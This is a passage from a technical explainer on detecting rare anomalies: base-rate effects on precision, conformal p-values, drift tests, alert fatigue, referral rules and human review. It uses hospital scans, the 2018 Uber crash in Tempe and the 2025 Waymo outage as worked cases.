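Let π be the base rate, d the share of true cases that raise an alarm, and a the false alarm rate. True cases that raise an alarm make up π × d of all inputs, and normal inputs that raise one make up (1 − π) × a. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two, which is Bayes' rule:

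precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

Suppose the hospital's detector catches 90% of the dangerous findings and has a false alarm rate of 1%. In a year it raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. A radiologist would have to check 112 alarms for each true finding. Lowering the false alarm rate would improve precision far more than catching all 100 findings, which would raise it only to 1.0%.

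| False alarm rate | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The classic statement of this argument comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% would still have 58% real alarms. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

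Fraud makes up 0.17% of the 284,807 card transactions described earlier, which Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) released as *creditcard*. That base rate is 17 times the hospital's. A detector that caught 90% of the fraud with a 1% false alarm rate would raise 443 true alarms and 2,843 false ones, for a precision of about 13%.

### What a high AUROC can hide

The AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a detector would have the same AUROC in both settings. Suppose the scores of ordinary and dangerous scans follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.99. To catch 90% of the findings, the hospital has to accept a false alarm rate of about 2.2%, which means 22,000 false alarms a year and a precision of 0.4%. A precision of 50% at the same detection rate would require an AUROC of about 0.9998.

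A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee higher precision, even on the same data. The card-fraud dataset's page on OpenML, a public repository, lists results for several simple classifiers. Naive Bayes, which treats each input variable as independent, had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for a small decision tree. Kappa, which measures agreement with the correct labels beyond chance, was 0.11 for naive Bayes and 0.79 for the tree. With fraud this rare, these kappa values imply that about 6% of the naive Bayes alarms were frauds, compared with at least 65% for the tree. Naive Bayes might do better at a stricter threshold, but you can't tell from its AUROC that it needs one.

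Hospitals already use alarms with low precision. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, every 15 minutes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. When they scored each prediction separately on whether sepsis began within four hours, precision was 2% to 4%.

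MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, and a precision of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but a higher precision, 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

Medical scans offer a closer comparison. In *Contribution of an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Ammari, Orfali Camez and colleagues (2024) tested software that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs on scans from about 3,000 cancer patients, 1.3% of whom had one. The first version found all 39 clots but raised 194 false alarms, a precision of 17%. A revised version, tested on nearly the same patients, found 36 of 37 clots with 68 false alarms, a precision of 35%. Some of the researchers work for the software's maker.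 At the base rate of the hospital's dangerous finding, even the revised version's precision would be only about 0.4%.

### Which measures to report

The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all detection rates. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the AUPRC differs from the AUROC in how it weights ranking mistakes, not in how it responds to rarity. Correcting any mistake between neighbouring scores raises the AUROC by the same amount, while the AUPRC rises more when the mistake lies among the highest scores. Many researchers nevertheless recommend replacing the AUROC with the AUPRC when true cases are rare. The study found 424 papers that made this recommendation, 167 of them without citing a source.

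The AUPRC therefore suits a team that can follow up only its top few candidates, such as molecules for an expensive drug trial. For early cancer screening, where a missed case is the worst error, McDermott and colleagues prefer the AUROC. They also found that selecting models by AUPRC favours groups where the condition is more common. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, one version of the selection procedure made ranking worse in the 1% group. A hospital could improve its overall AUPRC while getting worse at finding the disease in young patients, who rarely have it.

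Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, also reject the charge that the AUROC is misleading. But they add that no AUROC value, however high, shows that a model is useful. Besides the AUROC, they recommend a calibration plot (which compares predicted with observed risk), a plot of the predictions for patients with and without the disease, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit. Counted over a year, net benefit is

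net benefit = true alarms − (false alarms / false alarms accepted per true one)

The acceptable number of false alarms per dangerous finding is a medical judgement. In their example, surgeons who operate extensively on any ovarian tumour with at least a 10% risk of cancer accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. If the hospital accepts 99 false alarms per dangerous finding, the detector with a 1% false alarm rate has a net benefit of 90 − 9,999/99, or −11, so the hospital would be better off without it. A stricter threshold that caught only 70 findings, with 1,000 false alarms, would have a net benefit of about 60.

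The hospital should therefore report the detection rate, precision, alarms per day and net benefit at the threshold it will use. Test sets often contain a larger share of dangerous scans than the hospital sees in practice. If so, the hospital has to recalculate precision for its real base rate.

### Conformal p-values

To choose a threshold, the hospital has to know how often ordinary scans exceed it. Conformal p-values provide this without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of scores. Engineers set aside n normal calibration scans that the detector didn't train on, then rank each new scan among them:

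p = (1 + number of calibration scans scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 99 calibration scans score at least as high as a new scan, the new scan's p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 5%. With n calibration scans and no ties, a new normal scan is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. An alarm at p ≤ 5% therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

With n calibration scans, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 1,000 scans that is about 0.1%, so an alarm set at 0.009% would never sound. That threshold needs about 11,000 scans, roughly four days of the hospital's work. Someone has to check the scans before they are used for calibration, because 11,000 unchecked scans contain one dangerous finding on average. If the scan with that finding had the highest score, later findings with slightly lower scores would raise no alarm.

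Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that, even with clean data, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 11,000 scans, the alarm sounds only for scores above the highest calibration score, which can vary a lot from one calibration set to another. About one hospital in seven would have more than twice the intended false alarm rate. A hospital needs about 25,600 scans to be 90% confident that its rate is at most 0.009%. One of their proposed corrections extends the guarantee to every possible threshold at once, but it would require about 51,000 scans.

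A small p-value means that normal scans rarely score so high, but it is easy to misread as near-certainty that something is wrong. At the hospital's base rate, half of the alarms at a p-value of 0.009% would still be false.

Bates and colleagues also show how to limit the expected share of a batch's alarms that are false, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and flags the first r scans, where r is the largest number for which the r-th p-value is at most r × q/m. Here m is the size of the batch and q is the permitted share. For a day's 2,740 scans and a q of 50%, a lone alarm would need a p-value of at most 0.018%. But the limit applies to the daily share averaged over days, and a day without alarms counts as zero. No dangerous finding appears on about 277 days a year, and up to half of those days could have false alarms. Precision over the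 year could therefore fall below 50%.

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration scans and the new scans is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but drift violates the assumption. If scores follow a bell curve and a new scanner raises them by one standard deviation, a threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.009% will have a rate of 0.3%. The hospital would get about 3,000 false alarms a year instead of 90. If the scanner lowered the scores instead, there would be fewer alarms and more missed findings, and the hospital would be less likely to notice the problem.

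*ConfHit* (2026), a paper on conformal guarantees for computer-generated designs, points to extensions for covariate shift. These give more weight to calibration examples of kinds that have become more common. The hospital would need to estimate how its mix of scans had changed, and weighting can't correct for a scanner with no calibration scans.

### Detecting change in the whole stream

Drift may raise thousands of scores slightly without making any single scan look unusual. Corizzo and Faber point out that such changes come without warning, and that what counts as normal can change too. A load that is normal for a factory machine in winter may be a sign of trouble in summer, when the machine could overheat.

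A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. Let x be the day's average anomaly score, measured in standard deviations above its usual level:

new sum = max(0, old sum + x − 0.5)

The 0.5 is an allowance that lets ordinary fluctuations drain away. In this short series, an alarm sounds when the sum passes 4.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
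|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.9 (alarm) |

Day 3 has the highest score, but the sum falls afterwards. From day 6 the scores stay above normal, though below that peak, and the alarm sounds on day 10. If the daily averages are independent and follow a bell curve, these settings give a false alarm about every 336 days and detect an upward shift of one standard deviation after about eight days. Raising the limit from 4 to 5 gives a false alarm about every 930 days and detects the same shift after about ten days.

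The hospital needs both CUSUM and the p-value for each scan. The average of 2,740 independent scans has a standard deviation about 52 times smaller than that of a single scan, so CUSUM can detect a shift far too small to see in any one of them. But a single scan 10 standard deviations above normal raises the daily average by only a fifth of the average's standard deviation, so CUSUM would miss it, while a p-value would flag it at once. An odd scan means someone needs to look at that patient, while a CUSUM alarm means someone needs to check the scanners and recalibrate the threshold. Keeping a separate sum for each scanner makes the source easier to find.

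A test martingale needs only p-values, whereas CUSUM requires a known normal level and spread. The martingale tracks the stake of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the stream has changed. One simple bet multiplies the stake by 1/(2√p) after a scan with p-value p, a factor that averages 1 if nothing has changed. Four scans with p-values of 4%, 1%, 9% and 25% multiply the stake by 2.5, 5, 1.67 and 1, which brings it to about 21. In an unchanged stream, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how long the hospital keeps checking.

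However, the stake shrinks while the stream is normal. After 100 ordinary scans it would typically be about four billionths, and it would take a long time to recover once a change occurred. Engineers can restart the bet at intervals, but then the 5% limit applies to each bet separately, and false alarms build up over the years.

The p-values also have to be independent, which they are if each new scan is ranked among all earlier ones, with ties broken at random. P-values from one fixed calibration set aren't independent, because an unlucky set affects them all. Bates and colleagues showed that with three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, gave a false alarm 20.5% of the time when it was designed to give one 5% of the time.

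Adaptive conformal methods don't rely on exchangeability. They adjust the p-value cutoff after every scan:

new cutoff = old cutoff + γ × (target rate − error)

The error is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. Each false alarm makes the cutoff stricter, and each scan without one relaxes it slightly. In the long run, the false alarm rate approaches the target even if the stream changes. But with a target of 0.009% and γ at 0.005, one false alarm pushes the cutoff below zero, and none of the next 11,000 or so scans, about four days' worth, can raise an alarm. A smaller γ prevents this but makes the cutoff adapt more slowly. If the hospital counted every alarm as false until proven otherwise, the alarms from an outbreak of a new disease would make the detector less sensitive during the outbreak.

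Sometimes the stream returns to an earlier state, as when a hospital brings back a portable scanner each winter. Corizzo and Faber describe LIFEWATCH, a method that keeps a pool of past distributions, each with its own threshold. It compares small batches of new data with this pool using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one distribution would have to move to match another. The hospital could then reuse the portable scanner's old calibration.

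### Alert fatigue

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore true ones. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a scoping review, covers 48 studies of alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some studies, staff ignored alarms or switched them off. These counts measure how often studies report problems with alerts, not how many true alarms people miss because of them.

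Override rates can overstate alert fatigue, and acknowledgement rates can understate it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites earlier work in which clinicians overrode more than 90% of medication alerts, but *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns that an override may reflect a duplicate message or a sound clinical decision. In *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System*, nurses failed to acknowledge only 13 of 2,643 alerts over two years. But for 52% of the alerts, they recorded that a doctor already knew and treatment was under way, so many of those alerts may have told them nothing new.

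The evidence doesn't point to a level of precision at which people start to ignore alarms. Axelsson, drawing on research in power stations and other plants, thought that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, estimates that 40–50% of alarms from brain-bleed software are false in unselected emergency patients, but describes this as manageable because an alarm only leads a radiologist to read the scan sooner. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports a driving experiment in which participants ignored warnings whether reliability was high or low, contrary to some earlier studies.

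Timing and relevance also matter. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a qualitative study, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Some reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an alarm system works.

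One way to reduce the burden is to silence repeated alerts. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts deterioration in children's intensive care. The model made a prediction every 30 minutes, but after each alert it raised no others for 12 hours. Its developers had set the threshold to catch 80% of events in past data, and they hid the alerts from clinicians during the trial. Silencing would do little to reduce alerts from the hospital's scans, since most patients are scanned only once.

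An alarm budget would help more. If the radiologists can check ten alarms a day, the threshold has to limit alarms to 3,650 a year. At that limit, the bell-curve detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 73 of the 100 dangerous findings, with a precision of 2%. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how burdensome it is to act on an alarm.

When several conditions share one alarm budget, the rarest may get no alarms. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alarms for nine symptoms of cancer treatment. With a 10% alarm rate for each symptom, at least one alarm preceded 35.7% of treatments. A single risk threshold for all nine lowered this to 10% but produced no alarms for anxiety or nausea, which had the lowest rates of deterioration. The hospital should reserve part of its alarm budget for the dangerous finding, since a common finding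 will nearly always have the higher estimated risk.

### Labels that arrive late

The hospital can measure precision only after it learns which alarms were true. In the sepsis study, Wong and colleagues recorded how long before onset each true alarm came. At Oregon the median was 10.3 hours, but a quarter of true alarms came more than 81 hours before onset. A team that judged alarms after three days would count that quarter as false and might raise the threshold unnecessarily.

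Scans can get a label sooner, because a radiologist reads them anyway. Ammari and colleagues reported an average of 8.1 hours between the scan and the reading that found the clot, with a standard deviation of 15.5 hours. A finding that both the software and the radiologist miss may go unnoticed until the patient returns with symptoms. Labels for misses therefore tend to arrive last, so early figures overstate the detection rate.

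When cases are rare, it takes longer to notice that a detector has got worse. The hospital sees about eight dangerous findings a month. If it investigates whenever the detector misses three or more of eight, a detector that still catches 90% will trigger an investigation in about 4% of months, and one that has fallen to 70% will trigger it in only 45% of months. If confirmation takes another two months, the hospital may not learn of the fall for several months. CUSUM could pick up a change in the scans within days, but the hospital needs labels to tell whether the detector still catches the finding.

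## Acting safely before the case is understood

When an alarm sounds, the system has to act long before anyone can label the case or retrain the model. It can abstain (withhold its answer), slow down or stop, switch to a simpler controller such as an automatic emergency brake, or ask a person. In the hospital, abstaining is much the same as asking a person, because a radiologist can take over the scan and most patients can wait an hour. A car at 45 mph has no neutral option, because carrying on is also a decision and stopping in a traffic lane creates a new hazard.

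### When a referral is worth its cost

Selective prediction is the practice of letting a model answer some cases and refer the rest. The standard rule for choosing which to refer goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives it in a general form. The model works out the expected loss of each possible answer, takes the smallest, and refers the case if even that exceeds the cost of a referral:

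refer if min over answers a of (sum over classes y of p(y) × loss(y, a)) > cost of referral

If every wrong answer has a loss of 1, the expected loss of the most probable answer is 1 minus its probability. If a referral has a loss of c, the model should therefore refer whenever its top probability is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with two classes and c = 0.2, where the model answers if one class has a probability above 80% and otherwise refers. The model answers whether that probability is 88% or 96%, so its probabilities can be inexact as long as they fall on the right side of the threshold.

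In the hospital, errors have very different costs. Let an extra review cost 1 unit and a missed finding 1,000, and suppose for now that reviewers catch every finding. If a scan has a chance p of containing the finding, passing it as normal has an expected cost of 1,000p. Review pays when

1,000p > 1, or p > 0.1%

The detector with a 1% false alarm rate had a precision of 0.9%. Ignoring one of its alarms loses about 9 units on average and reviewing it costs 1, so each alarm is worth reviewing even though about 99 in 100 are false. Over a year, reviewing all 10,089 alarms costs 10,089 units and prevents 90,000 units of loss. Giving all million scans an extra review would cost 1,000,000 units and prevent 100,000 units of loss.

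Whether an alarm justifies a review depends on how large the loss from a missed finding is relative to the loss from a review. If a missed finding counted as a loss of only 100 units, the threshold would be 1% and the same alarms would narrowly fail to justify a review. This is why the detector had a negative net benefit earlier, when the hospital accepted only 99 false alarms per finding.

Precision is also an average over all alarms, while the rule applies to each scan. If the scores of ordinary and dangerous scans follow bell curves of equal width, a scan right at this detector's threshold has only a 0.07% chance of containing the finding. The hospital should raise the threshold until that chance reaches 0.1%. It would then review about 7,400 alarms instead of 10,089, and would miss about two of the 90 findings it now catches.

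Chow's rule fails if p is badly wrong. A classifier that gives an unknown disease a 96% probability of being a familiar one will keep the case when it should refer it. The anomaly detector therefore needs to be able to force a referral, however confident the classifier is.

### Reviewers who miss cases

If reviewers catch only a fraction r of the findings they are shown, each review prevents less harm on average, so the threshold rises to 0.1% / r.

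Evidence on r comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms in the workflow then showed cancer, close to the share of true cases among the hospital's alarms. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings also differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

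With r at 70%, the threshold rises only to 0.14%, so an alarm with 0.9% precision is still well worth reviewing. Reviewers would have to miss nearly nine in ten findings before review stopped being worthwhile. But the hospital would find 63 of the 100 dangerous findings a year through alarms, not 90. Reviewers can also raise false alarms of their own. In the clinic, the radiologists called 20% of the inserted normal cases abnormal. If the hospital's reviewers did the same, they would order about 2,000 unnecessary follow-ups a year, and review would no longer be worthwhile if each follow-up cost more than about 26 units.

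Laboratory experiments show a similar pattern with ordinary volunteers. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites one in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies have consistently found that people demand more evidence before reporting a rare target, rather than becoming worse at distinguishing it. Feedback can strengthen this tendency, because a long run of confirmed negatives teaches people to expect another. The hospital's reviewers would get this kind of feedback from 99 of every 100 alarms.

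That suggests mixing known positive cases into the review queue and telling reviewers when they miss one. The method needs care, because Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn. Even if inserted cases didn't improve detection, they would let the hospital measure r, as Evans and colleagues suggest.

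### What people do when a model defers to them

Researchers often evaluate selective prediction by simulation. They combine the model's answers on the cases it keeps with answers that people gave earlier, without the model, on the cases it refers. This assumes that the model doesn't affect how people judge the cases it refers to them.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians. Each judged nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, deciding whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without a model. For the other six, one group saw all the model's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the incorrect ones. These are the results for the conditions where the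 model's prediction was wrong or withheld:

| Setting | Accuracy | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Incorrect predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to the usual level, but clinicians still missed more conditions than they did without the model. Some may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though all of them had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, though this comparison was exploratory. Accuracy was lower than without the model (55% against 62%), but the difference was not statistically significant. A real system might do worse, because the researchers chose which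 predictions to withhold using the known diagnoses, which wouldn't be available in practice.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) found a more favourable effect. Participants looked for animals in wildlife photographs that a model had deferred. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told that the model had deferred. Adding the model's prediction to that message lowered accuracy. The model in this study handed over the whole question, while Jabbour and colleagues withheld only some predictions. The predictions left on the screen may have drawn attention away from the missing ones. The hospital would probably do better to refer the whole scan for a fresh reading than to leave one line of the model's report blank.

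Bondi and colleagues' figures also show how hard referred cases can be. In the data used to design the system, individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of the photographs correctly. On the referred photographs, participants' accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A hospital that estimates its reviewers' accuracy from ordinary scans may badly overestimate their accuracy on referred ones.

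Referral can still work well. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied software at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing any alert. If they judged it normal but the software found it highly suspicious, an alert asked them to look again and marked the suspicious area. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. At least 9% of the alerts were therefore correct, about ten times the precision of the hospital's alarms. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study wasn't a randomised comparison, but all 204 cancers were in mammograms that a radiologist had first judged normal.

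### Reviewers who fall behind

These second looks take time. In the German study, the median reading time was 99 seconds for mammograms with an alert, compared with 16 seconds for those the software had tagged as normal. At 99 seconds each, reviewing the hospital's 28 alarms a day would take about 46 minutes.

A team that can handle the average number of alarms may still fall far behind, because alarms come in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and varying review times, the average time from alarm to completed review is

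1 / (reviews possible per day − alarms per day)

If the team can do 40 reviews a day, an alarm takes about two hours to clear. At 30 a day it takes ten hours, and at 28 almost three days.

If alarms come in faster than reviewers can check them, the backlog grows without limit and the hospital has to leave some unreviewed. Suppose reviewers can check only ten a day. If they take alarms as they come and drop the rest, they will see about 33 of the 90 findings that raised an alarm. If the hospital sets the threshold to raise only ten alarms a day, they will see about 82, assuming the same bell curves as before. Reviewing one scan now means giving up another, so the cost of a review rises above 1 unit. A scan at the new threshold has a 0.25% chance of containing the finding, so the hospital is in effect setting that cost at about 2.5 units. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states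 Chow's rule with a referral cost that varies from case to case, and the hospital could let the cost vary with workload too.

### Tempe: braking that waited for certainty

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

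| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
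| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its class. For example, it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman crossing the road as a stationary object that had just appeared. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path, so it was least cautious about objects it could not identify. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

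The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. The system then suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. It was designed not to brake at maximum just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

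Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, since hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. But Chow's rule extends to more than two actions, and slowing gently was a milder option. Suppose that continuing causes 1,000 units of harm if there is a hazard and none otherwise. Slowing gently always causes 1 unit, plus 100 if there is a hazard, while braking hard always causes 20, plus 10 if there is a hazard. The car then minimizes expected harm by continuing if the chance of a hazard is below about 0.1%, slowing gently between 0.1% and 21%, and braking hard above that. With numbers like these, a car would slow for an object near its path whose classification kept changing, even before identifying it.

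The car also had a simpler controller, Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving. It also changed its own system to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it, and to brake even when it could not avoid a crash.

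That left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and criticised Uber for removing the second operator and rarely checking what operators did. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so operators had to stay alert for an event that very rarely happened there.

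### San Francisco: many cautious cars at once

The system in Tempe requested help too late, whereas robotaxis in San Francisco requested it too often on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that a power failure darkened traffic lights across the city and affected up to 130,000 customers. Videos showed driverless cars from Alphabet's Waymo standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

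Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. During a large power outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed responses and added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo had introduced these checks when it had fewer cars, and said they had worked in smaller outages. It eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

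Waymo did not say how many requests it received or how long cars waited, but an invented example shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose a remote team can answer five requests a minute and normally gets two. If an outage raises the number of requests to 20 a minute, the backlog grows by 15 a minute. After 20 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait an hour.

Staffing for average demand relies on cars needing help independently of each other, but a power failure affects them all at once. The hospital faces the same risk when drift raises many scores at once. Reviewing those alarms one by one would be wrong because they would all have the same cause.

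According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. Stopping may be the safest choice for one car in an unclear situation but still be a bad rule for hundreds, especially when fire engines need the same road.

Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests to remote assistants in the next blackout, but it also means fewer human checks. Those checks are fallible, and a remote assistant has given a robotaxi a wrong answer about a school bus. However, the remedy addresses only a cause that Waymo now knows about. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance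 Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also cut the mobile network that carries the cars' requests. A car therefore needs a fallback, such as leaving the traffic lane and parking if no reply arrives within a set time.

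## Finding, labelling and multiplying rare cases

A single unusual scan that a hospital's model handles badly is rarely enough to retrain the model. After a radiologist has dealt with the scan, engineers save the original file with the model's output, then search for more cases of the same kind. Experts label the results, and if there are still too few cases, engineers can create artificial variants.

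### Where candidates come from

Some methods find candidate rare cases by selecting scans the model is uncertain about, so they miss the scans it gets wrong with high confidence, no matter how many of these arrive.

| Source | Does it catch confident errors? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alarms | Rarely, if the score measures confidence; sometimes, if it measures distance from the training data | Collects more of what the detector already notices |
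| Disagreement between models | Only if the other model makes different mistakes | Models trained on the same data often share mistakes |
| Human takeovers, as when a driver grabs the wheel | Yes, if the person notices | People also step in when nothing is wrong |
| Near misses, such as sudden hard braking | Yes, if the error had visible effects | Misses errors that happened to do no harm |
| Complaints | Yes | Late and incomplete |
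| Outside reports, such as a warning from another hospital | Yes, including kinds the service has never met | The original data may be unavailable |

The hospital can find confident errors with little extra work, because radiologists already read every scan. Software can list each scan where the model's confidence was at least 95% and the radiologist's final report contradicted its output. The hospital will find errors that the model and the radiologist share only through complaints, later diagnoses or outside reports.

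The absence of a complaint doesn't mean the model was right. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) studies a learner that can ask about any example but gets an answer only if the example is positive, and even then only with some probability. The paper was motivated by advertising and anomaly detection, but complaints have a similar structure. Suppose the model and the radiologists miss ten dangerous findings a year and three of those patients complain. If engineers treat the other seven scans as confirmed normal, they will train the next model to miss such findings.

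### What fifty true cases cost

Suppose the hospital wants 50 new labelled examples of the dangerous finding. Only 1 in 10,000 scans contains it, so experts would have to label about 500,000 randomly sampled scans. If they labelled only scans flagged by alarms with a precision of 0.9%, they would need to label about 5,600. At one minute per scan, labelling the flagged scans would take 93 hours, compared with 8,300 hours for the random sample.

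Using the detector's alarms to find rare cases saves labour but not much time. The detector raises only 90 true alarms a year, so collecting 50 takes nearly seven months. Running the detector on scans from earlier years would be faster.

All 50 would also be findings that the detector already catches. The ten it misses each year are spread among about 990,000 scans without an alarm, so finding one of them by random sampling takes about 99,000 labels on average. To learn from the detector's misses, the hospital needs sources that don't depend on it.

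### How Waymo mined its driving logs

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo extracted unusual scenes from its driving logs to create an open dataset for end-to-end driving, in which a single model turns camera images into a planned path. The dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each.

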